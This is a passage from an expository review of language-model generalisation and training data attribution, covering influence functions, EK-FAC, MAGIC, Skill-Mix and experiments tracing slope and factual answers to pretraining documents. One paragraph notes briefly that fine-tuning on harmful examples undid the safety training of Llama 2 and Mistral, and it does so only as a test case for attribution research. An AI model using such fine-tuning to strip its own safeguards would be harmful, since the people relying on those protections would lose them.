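These thresholds cannot be applied to web text, because it is unclear what would count as one task there. Finding a slope, for example, might be its own task or one case of solving linear equations. Evidence from real pretraining data still points the same way. Gan and colleagues review studies in which models trained on a mixture of sources consistently beat models trained on one. They also describe a selection method called D4, which removes near-duplicates and picks documents with varied meanings. D4 sped up training and improved accuracy on later tests. But these studies measure general performance, and a mixture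 of sources could help just by covering more subjects.

### Rules and facts in one network

A language model has to learn both general rules, such as the slope formula, and individual facts, such as what the gene PAX6 does. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses mathematically when one learner can do both. In the model, each training example is a random point labelled +1 or −1. For most points, a fixed rule sets the label according to which side of a boundary the point lies on. For the rest, which represent facts, a coin toss sets the label, so the learner can only memorise it. The learner isn't told which points follow the rule, but it has to recall the random labels and apply the rule to new points.

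The simplest learner, which can only draw a straight boundary, couldn't both learn the rule and memorize the random labels well. The more closely it fitted the random labels, the further its boundary moved from the true one. A more flexible learner, with many more parameters, could recall nearly all the random labels and still apply the rule well. In Farné and colleagues' example, a tenth of the labels were random and there were only about two data points per dimension. With so little data, even a perfect reasoner would get 20.1% of new points wrong, and the flexible learner got 20.3% wrong at best.

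The learner could learn the rule and store exceptions because one component of its representation lined up with the rule and the others had room for the exceptions. An equally large learner with a different mathematical form couldn't do both at once, so size alone wasn't enough. In tests on images, networks that learned their own representation did better than learners with a fixed one, though the theory doesn't yet explain how training brings this about.

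In Farné and colleagues' analysis, spare capacity lets a model hold both rules and facts, whereas Morris and colleagues' models generalised only once they ran out of capacity. The two results are compatible if limited capacity is one of several pressures towards learning a rule, alongside weight decay and the number of documents that favour the same rule. Either way, memorising many facts is poor evidence that a model has no general procedures.

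### Combining skills that never occurred together

The networks discussed so far each had one rule to learn, but most real text calls for several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023) start from that observation in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* and try to derive how skills improve as the loss falls.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" treats a language as a large set of skills and a much larger set of short texts. It assumes that understanding a text takes k skills, drawn at random. One example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To see who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow "because" and know something about city politics. A model without these skills might split its probability evenly between the councilmen and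 the demonstrators. Its loss on a question about the pronoun would be ln 2, or about 0.69, while a human reader's would be zero.

Arora and Goyal call this avoidable part of the loss the excess. They take its size from an existing scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of real models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, and the other two terms are the excess loss. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves that excess.

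Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts. Each text's skills are drawn at random, so any large group of texts involves nearly all skills about equally, and most skills can't have many more than their share of the failures. With eight skills per text, the basic form of Arora and Goyal's theorem guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model misunderstands no more than about 31% of the texts that use them. With 16 skills per text, the figure is about 24%. Texts that require more skills teach more, so a university textbook would teach more than a primary school reader.

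The theorem extends to combinations of skills if we join texts in pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model misunderstands either half. This doubles the failure rate. Each joined text also has 2k skills, which we can group into k random pairs. If the model's excess loss then halves, the failure rate returns to its original value, and the original theorem applies to pairs of skills. So a model ten times larger, with ten times the data, should handle pairs as well as the earlier model handled single skills. After three such steps, the model should handle most combinations of eight skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² such combinations, and a training set of 10¹³ tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

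The conclusion depends on questionable assumptions. Real texts don't mix skills at random. A page about slopes also involves fractions and coordinates, but hardly ever irony. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as mathematics and news, but then their theory can't predict which cluster's loss will fall. They also assume that errors in understanding closely track the excess loss. Part of that loss comes from names, dates and habits of phrasing, and a model can reduce that part by storing facts or picking up a house style.

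A less obvious problem is that the theory assumes models can handle new combinations of skills. The scaling law it relies on describes loss on text the model hasn't trained on. If that text contains mostly new combinations, a falling loss already means that the model is handling them. The theory shows that this success must be spread over most skills, but it doesn't explain how a network achieves it.

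### The Skill-Mix test

Arora and Goyal then helped build a test of the idea, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and the logical step called modus ponens, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt combines k random skills with a random topic, and the model must show all the skills in a text of at most k − 1 sentences. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes per answer with four skills.

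GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of combinations for which the best of three attempts earned full marks. In the strict version, Yu and colleagues left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
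| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, strict version | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

These were leading models in 2023, and current ones are far stronger, but the scores matter here for a calculation about novelty. Yu and colleagues estimated from a public collection of web text that a skill outside the commonest 17 appears in at most 1.44% of short passages, that a topic appears in at most 0.22%, and that the collection has at most 50 billion passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of five-skill combinations that any passage already shows is at most

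0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

In the strict version, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations of five skills. Even if it could copy an answer for every combination that appears in the collection, its successes on 5% of the combinations would be new. With six skills, only 0.1% of combinations appear in the collection and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so almost all its successes would be new. With four skills, the same formula gives a share above 1, so it can't show that any of GPT-4's successes were new.

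The argument is weakest in assuming that skills appear independently of one another. Writers who use one rhetorical device may well use others nearby, which would make combinations more common than the formula allows. Yu and colleagues could check independence only for pairs of skills, and they had no access to GPT-4's training data. Grading is also noisy. Five language researchers who graded a sample disagreed with one another more than GPT-4 disagreed with their average, and Llama 2 favoured other Llama models when it acted as grader. The six-skill result has a wide margin and could hold despite a good deal of error from these sources, but the five-skill result has very little margin.

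The test also doesn't show where the individual skills come from. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry, and the prompt included a definition and an example. Skill-Mix therefore supports the narrower claim that a model can combine familiar skills in ways its training text probably never did.

### Inferring what no document states

Many documents can also together imply something that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with meaningless names, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements revealed this. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't guess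 the city from its neighbours, and blurred the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had learned in pretraining.

Ten models each trained once on 25,225 statements about five such places. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, without any statements in the prompt or a chance to reason in writing, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The new statements determined only the location, so the models must have learned from pretraining that Paris is there and what people eat in it.

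GPT-3.5 seems to have learned the city's location during training, as that is the one setting that lowers the loss on thousands of statements at once. The models probably didn't store the distances and work out the city when asked, because GPT-3.5 failed when it had up to 200 of the statements in its prompt.

Other tasks in the study tested whether models could learn rules. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions could often write out a correct definition. They correctly defined x + 14 and, in a separate run, x + 883, which probably has few worked examples in the pretraining data. They could also find the input that produces a given output, although they had only seen the input first in training. The reversal curse doesn't seem to apply here, presumably because the model had learned a rule it could invert rather than an arbitrary link between two names.

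The failures were just as plain:

- Models struggled with functions that both multiply and add.
- When they had to combine two learned functions, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points for applying one after the other, and by 20 for adding or subtracting them.
- When the data mixed two functions without naming either, the models usually couldn't pick out the right pair, though they did better than chance.
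- After training on coin tosses, they were poor at stating a coin's bias. Even so, the probabilities they gave were enough to tell 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models, a distinction that takes at least 122 tosses to make with 90% confidence.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Related work has found that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour that their training examples only demonstrated. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as the same kind of inference.

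All of this happened during fine-tuning, on thousands of consecutive statements about the same few things. In pretraining, the clues to one hidden fact would be scattered among millions of unrelated pages, so each small gain could fade before the next clue arrived. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make such inferences harder, but add that the greater variety of pretraining text could also help.

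## How the influence of one document is estimated

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled the training data or at least knew what was in it. To study how a finished language model learned to find slopes, they have to start from one of its answers and work back through an enormous collection of documents. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to an output. The prompt and answer being studied are together called the query.

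### Retraining without the document

The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining. Researchers would train the model again on everything except one document and measure the query both times:

effect of the document = loss on the query without it − loss on the query with it

A positive number means that the document helped. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call the test infeasible for large models because every document needs its own training run. The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 used about 720 million sequences, so measuring the effect of each one would take about 720 million more runs.

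Even one such run would be hard to interpret, because two runs on identical data produce different models if their random starting parameters or document order differ. The difference between the models can easily exceed the effect of one document. Averaging over many runs, as in the definition of counterfactual memorisation, would help but would require many times more computation.

### The influence formula

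Influence functions use calculus to estimate a document's influence without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply them to large language models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

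The trick is to give the document a little extra weight, ε, and ask how the trained model would shift. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss J over all documents. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this is still true of the new minimum after the extra weight has moved it:

∇J(θ) + ε × ∇L(document) = 0

Here ∇ means "the gradient of" and L is the loss on the document. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

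H × dθ/dε + ∇L(document) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. To get from the parameters to the query, we multiply by the gradient of whatever we are measuring on the query, called f:

I = −∇f(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

This is the document's influence. Adding one extra copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, where N is the number of training documents, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/N.

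The gradient of the query measure shows which parameter changes would affect this answer. The gradient of the document's loss, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the document moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts that movement for its effect on all the other documents. The document can hardly shift the parameters in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move there makes the model worse at many other texts, but it can shift them further where the loss is flat.

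In an example network with two parameters, the gradient of the query's loss is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0), so it affects only the first parameter, and document B has the gradient (0, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain product with the query gradient | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
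| Influence on the query's loss | −2 × 1/4 = −0.5 | −1 × 1/0.5 = −2 |

A matters twice as much as B by the plain product, but B matters four times as much as A by the influence formula, because the rest of the data constrains the first parameter eight times more strongly than the second. Both scores are negative because both documents would help by lowering the loss on the query.

### Reading a score

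Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of the whole answer instead of its loss. This flips the sign, so helpful documents get positive scores. They take a score of 1 to mean that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 multiplies it by e^0.1, or about 1.1, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 22%.

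Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare in their largest model, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. Training as a whole raises an answer's log-probability by far more. If a model starts by guessing at random among 50,000 tokens and ends up giving every correct token a probability of one half, the log-probability of a 50-token answer rises by about 500. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers they examined came from many documents acting together.

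### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Most attribution methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of the table for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC then assumes that the values entering the layer are statistically independent of the gradients arriving at its outputs. Under that assumption, two tables with a million entries each are enough to build the block. These two tables also give a set of directions that each have a separate curvature, as the two parameters do in the example.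 Finally, the "eigenvalue correction" measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which reduces some of the error from the independence assumption. Inverting the table then takes only one division per direction.

Adding a small constant, called damping, to every curvature keeps very flat directions from producing enormous scores. Grosse and colleagues use a tenth of the layer's average curvature. In the two-parameter example, that would be 0.225, and the scores would become −0.47 and −1.38.

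Computing the gradients of every document in a pretraining collection takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. First, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it discards documents that use the same method in different words, which are the most interesting ones if the question is about skills. Second, they compressed the query gradients enough to hold hundreds of them in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences, still a fraction of the collection, so they probably missed some documents with higher scores. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

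TrackStar, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compresses the training gradients too and stores them in a searchable index. A researcher can then compare a query with every document, without a word filter. The study's index covered 365 million passages, the entire pretraining collection of an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar estimates curvature in one pass over the compressed gradients.

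Plain gradient similarity takes the least compute and leaves out the curvature, as in the middle row of the table above. Grosse and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC on a model with 810 million parameters. The documents that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those that plain similarity ranked highest had no noticeable relation to it.

### Following the training run

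The influence formula uses only the finished model, so it takes no account of when the model saw a document. Unrolling methods do, by following the document's effect through the rest of training. Under simple gradient descent, a document gives the parameters a small push when it comes up, and each later update shrinks the push:

push after an update = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × push before it

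With a learning rate of 0.1 and the curvatures from the example, each update leaves 60% of the remaining push in the steep direction and 95% in the flat one. After ten updates, 0.6% of the original push is left in the steep direction and 60% in the flat one. This is one way to picture the fading that Chang and colleagues measured for inserted facts.

The same arithmetic explains the inverse curvature in the influence formula. If training used the document at every update, pushes of 0.1 would build up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25 in the steep direction and 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2 in the flat one. These are the inverse curvatures, 1/4 and 1/0.5. So the formula describes the effect of using a document repeatedly until the parameters settle, whereas a single pass over the data uses each document only once.

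Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every update, which is too much to store for a large model. Bae and colleagues developed an approximation called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needed only six saved copies of the model in their experiments. It can also handle training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by instruction tuning, which the ordinary formula can't separate.

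*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. The method starts with the query measure at the end of training and works backwards one update at a time. At each update, it reloads the saved state and the batch of documents, records how a change in each document's weight would have altered the final measure, and passes the gradient back to the previous update.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a different random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its loss on a test question with the loss they had predicted. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97. On the same task, EK-FAC and TRAK, another established method, did no better than chance.

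That result reflects poorly on the methods that use less compute, though it concerns fine-tuning. MAGIC is impractical for most questions about pretraining because each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on the result, which is often not true of ordinary training, especially at the start. One remedy is to leave the first few hundred updates out of the analysis. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the compute requirement by compressing the calculation so that it can serve many queries at once.

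### What the scores estimate in an unfinished network

The derivation above assumed that training had reached a single point of lowest loss. Training of large language models stops well before that, and a network with billions of parameters has many equally good solutions. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions. If the second curvature in the example were −0.5 instead of 0.5, document B's score would change from −2 to +2, and a helpful document would look harmful.

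Researchers avoid this by adding the damping and replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related table whose curvatures are never negative. But this changes what the formula computes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two were real errors, which came from treating a curved relationship as a straight line and solving the equations only roughly. For most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the other three, which arise because retraining starts from scratch, damping keeps the parameters near their present values, and a model that hasn't finished training would go on changing anyway.

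What the scores do match is called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that minimise

average change in the model's outputs on the training data + ε × loss on the document + (λ/2) × (distance from the present parameters)²

where λ is the damping. Put in words, it starts from the model as it is and asks how the model would change if it had to do slightly better on this document while disturbing its other predictions, and its parameters, as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the point: the damped formula gives the exact influence on this different object.

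Bae and colleagues regard this as good news, since the scores are "accurate answers to a different question". One of the gaps even counts in the scores' favour. If leave-one-out retraining also trains an unfinished model for longer, part of the change it measures comes from the extra training rather than from the document.

The substitute question concerns small adjustments to a finished network, so it can miss part of how a skill was learned. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of a new circuit or a large-scale reorganisation of what the network represents. For example, a page about fractions may get a low score if it helped a model build its method for division early in training but the model no longer needs the page. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document played no part in teaching a skill.

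### Tests with known sources

A good match to the proximal Bregman response function confirms that the scores were calculated correctly. To check separately whether the highest-scoring documents are the right ones, researchers need cases where they know the source.

Influence methods did poorly in an early test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. The harmful examples undid the models' safety training, and the harmless ones alone did not, so it was fairly clear that the harmful examples were behind a harmful answer. When harmful examples made up half of the data, influence methods ranked one of them as the top source at least 82% of the time. When they made up 8%, the best method did so 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 21% for Mistral. Simply comparing the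 model's internal states on the training example and the answer worked at least 96% of the time.

The methods did much better on simple arithmetic problems of ten kinds, where the top-scoring training example was of the same kind as the test problem in 94% to 99% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results on other tasks to errors in approximating the curvature, the uncertain state of training, and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Their study provides little evidence about pretraining today because it used small fine-tuning sets, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and did not test EK-FAC or TrackStar.

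Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a much stricter test on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each thing a model might learn, they found the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences must have mattered for those items. They then tested whether influence scores would find those sentences among about 5 million.

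The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". At the largest data size, removal lowered accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the feature being tested, using the best of three influence methods.

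| What the model learned | Correct and incorrect example | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Agreement of "himself" and "herself" | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
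| Facts, general text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | at most 26% |

The low figures for grammar look better on inspection, because most of the other sentences in the top ten were still related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Retraining by Dai and colleagues suggests that such indirect evidence does contribute. In about 30% of the hits for words that need a negative, the training sentence used a different word from the test sentence, such as "ever" where the test had "anymore", so something more general than a shared word must connect the two sentences.

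Facts are harder to judge. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of a fact's two entities (Paris or France, for example), and only 19% named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the practice of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. But the count was strict, because a sentence had to name both entities to be a hit. The researchers had also removed sentences naming only one entity if that entity was fairly rare, so some apparent misses were among the sentences whose removal made the model lose the fact. A model may answer correctly partly because it has seen "France" so often, in which case the sentences that name only France are a true source of its answer.

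K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines, found the "himself" sentences perfectly, presumably because the two test sentences differ only in that word. It matched the influence methods on word order and did worse on the rest.

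Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that plausibly depend on particular sentences, since otherwise there would be nothing to remove. Finding a slope probably depends less on particular sentences, because it draws on subtraction, division, coordinates and algebraic notation, each of which appears in an enormous number of documents. If influence scores are only partly reliable for "himself", a list of the top ten documents for a slope problem is likely to contain plenty of noise. Averages are more reliable. In most of the comparisons, sentences with the pattern scored higher on average than sentences without it, so claims about kinds of document are safer than claims about a single page. However, the models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one per setting.

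### Random seeds, groups and look-alikes

One objection to all attribution is that a model's behaviour depends partly on chance. The same data can produce different models, because the result also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its documents. No list of documents can explain the seed's effect. Ilyas and Engstrom reply that once the seed is fixed, the data determine the result completely, so one can ask what this particular model would have done with different data. Averaging the answers over several seeds gives the effect on models in general. The reply works, but somebody investigating one model's strange output needs the answer for that model, while a claim that code teaches models to find slopes needs the average. Few studies of large models have enough compute to estimate that average.

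Another objection is that researchers usually estimate the effect of a group of documents by adding up its members' scores, which can miss the group's combined effect. Suppose two pages state the slope formula and either is enough to teach the skill. Removing one page has no effect, so the two scores add up to zero, but if both are removed, the model loses the skill. The problem is worst for the documents most likely to teach a skill, because there are many of them and they can substitute for one another.

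MAGIC's results show that adding up scores can work, since that is how it made its predictions for random groups. But those groups were small, and accuracy fell as they grew to 20% of the data. Because they were random, most of the pages similar to a removed page also stayed in. Choosing documents by their scores is a harder case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing small clusters of high-scoring tokens within documents cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

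Part of the problem in that case was that whole documents were the wrong unit, which is also relevant to the objection that influence scores simply reward texts that look like the query. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied this objection using invented facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects. They then varied one property of the data at a time and, for each fact with N documents, checked how many of those documents were among the N with the highest scores.

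EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time when each function had one document, and 45% of the right documents when each function had 50 with different wording. With the same change, TRAK fell from about 90% to under 10%, and it dropped to almost nothing when the researchers added documents that copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method found more than 32%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to identify. Comparing internal states, which did best in Li and colleagues' test, did poorly.

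Yu and colleagues found two causes. The evidence in a document usually sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text drowns it out. The other cause lies in the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

When the model assigns a token a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. A document that the model has learned thoroughly therefore barely affects the scores, even at the token that states the fact. Using the right-hand gradient without the factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one setting with look-alikes, plain gradient similarity rose from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate test with retraining.

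Resemblance distorts the standard scores, but this can be partly corrected. It is less clear how well the correction works for pretraining, where nobody has a list of the right documents. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a useful control for resemblance in the form of "anti-documents", which keep the topic, names and much of the wording of an invented article but lack the facts needed for the answer. A method that only detects resemblance will rank them highly. For slopes, an anti-document might be a page that discusses steepness and coordinates at length but never shows the change in y divided by the change in x.

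Estimates of a document's influence also depend on the method used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same type agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but methods of different types (based on gradients, internal states or shared words) agreed little. A pattern that shows up with only one type of method could therefore reflect the method more than the model.

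### Five kinds of claim

Researchers use attribution scores to support quite different conclusions. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are different actions, and that an estimate of one action's effect does not establish the effects of the others. The influence formula estimates the effect of a small change in weight. Matlin and colleagues also separate five kinds of claim by the evidence each needs.

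| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed | Attribution scores, for a stated measure and a stated change to the data | Whether such documents would be useful in later training |
| This property explains their contribution | Inspection of their content, wording and structure, and of rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
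| The relationship holds for unseen cases | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data in this way helps | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's computation in this way | A separately tested account of how data, internal representations and behaviour are connected | Which data to use next |

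A high score for the JavaScript function that calculates a slope is evidence that it contributed to a model's answer, in the limited sense defined by the influence formula. The score doesn't show whether the model benefited from the slope formula, the variable names or the practice of checking for a vertical line. To find out, researchers could score similar functions that lack the slope formula, then predict which documents will score highly for slope problems not yet examined. Even a correct prediction would only be about scores. Researchers would have to train models with and without such code to show that it improves their work with slopes. Showing that a model divides the change in y by the change in x would require looking inside the network.

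## Which documents lie behind facts and which behind reasoning

If a model answers factual questions by recall but solves reasoning problems by applying procedures, attribution scores should point to separate documents for each fact and shared documents for problems of the same kind. Since 2023, several groups have looked for this difference in models with billions of parameters.

### Shared words in small models, shared methods in large ones

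Grosse and colleagues used four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, to trace an AI assistant's answers and some plain sentence completions back to training documents. In one query, a word problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so she sells 48 + 24 = 72 altogether.

For the smallest model, the top source is a legal text about the clips that should have kept an elevator car from falling. It shares the word "clips" with the problem but contains no mathematics. For the largest model, one of the top sources calculates the average number of friends in a group of four girls. It doesn't mention clips but adds up numbers for named people one step at a time.

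The example slightly simplifies the data. The text about friends ranked second, behind a solution to a trigonometry problem. For the small model, Grosse and colleagues skipped five texts that only repeated words such as "add". They skipped texts like these throughout because the influence came from a few tokens, but they don't know whether such scores are errors or real effects.

Other queries showed the same change with model size. One was code for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Grosse and colleagues had replaced the names with letters such as A, B and C. The small model's top source repeated those letters, while the large model's top sources included a binary search written in another programming language with ordinary names. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and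 Turkish translations, but their influence grew with each larger model.

The top-ranked texts changed less with model size for factual sentences. For "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", texts that contain the answer ranked high at every size. For famous quotations such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 texts all contained nearly the same passage. So the method can detect memorisation, at least in plain cases, but Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary answers.

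In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The scan covered several million sequences, so this 1% is tens of thousands of sequences rather than a few, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues call the percentage a crude measure because it leaves out every sequence with a negative score.

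This generalisation was surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts about the invented Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and computed how much each would influence the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Texts with the description before the name had high influence, even when reworded. Texts with the name first had much less, and deleting the description from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. This is the reversal curse again, measured here through the influence of training texts.

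The effect extends to translation, which is closer to a skill. One training text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. The same text scored 0.030 when each pair was reversed, hardly more than a text with only the Mandarin (0.020). Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network processes the words in its input in its lower layers and the words it is about to produce in its upper layers, so an update to one set of layers does not change the other. They add that training might teach reversals in ways the scores do not capture.

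### Eighty questions and five million documents

Ruis and colleagues compared factual and reasoning questions using two Cohere models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as "In which year did the Beinecke Library open?", chosen so that it got half of them right. It also answered 40 reasoning questions. Half of these asked for the slope of a line through two points and were the same for both models. The rest were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger. Each model could solve at least 80% of problems of each type it was given, and no answer was a fraction.

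Ruis and colleagues then drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens from the whole course of pretraining, about 2.5 billion tokens, and scored every document against every question with EK-FAC. The models wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning answers were usually longer and gave a document more text to influence. To make the scores comparable, the researchers divided each one by the information in the answer:

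score per nat = influence / (−log p(answer))

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the model gives an answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰, that answer contains 10 nats of information.

These scores measure a document's effect on an answer's probability, and a document could make an answer more probable without making the model more accurate. Ruis and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, many of which call for counting or subtraction, then repeated the fine-tuning with 2,000 of the questions removed. Accuracy was 57% when they removed questions at random and 38% when they removed the ones with the highest scores.

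### Slope questions share their sources

Each question in the main study has its own list of 5 million scores. The lists for two questions correlate if the same documents help both and the same documents hurt both. If a model looks up the answer to each slope problem separately, the lists for different slope problems should barely correlate.

In the smaller model, the lists for slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, while those for factual questions averaged 0.06. In the larger model, the average for factual questions was 0.03, and the correlations between slope questions were the strongest in the study. One pair of slope questions used the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) and the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64). The model's two answers were identical apart from the numbers, and the lists for the two questions had a correlation of 0.89.

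Ruis and colleagues stress that the correlations are statistically significant, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.01 would be, so the size of the correlation matters more. A correlation of 0.32 means that documents' scores for one slope question account for about a tenth of the variation in their scores for another (0.32² ≈ 0.10), so most of the variation is specific to the question or noise.

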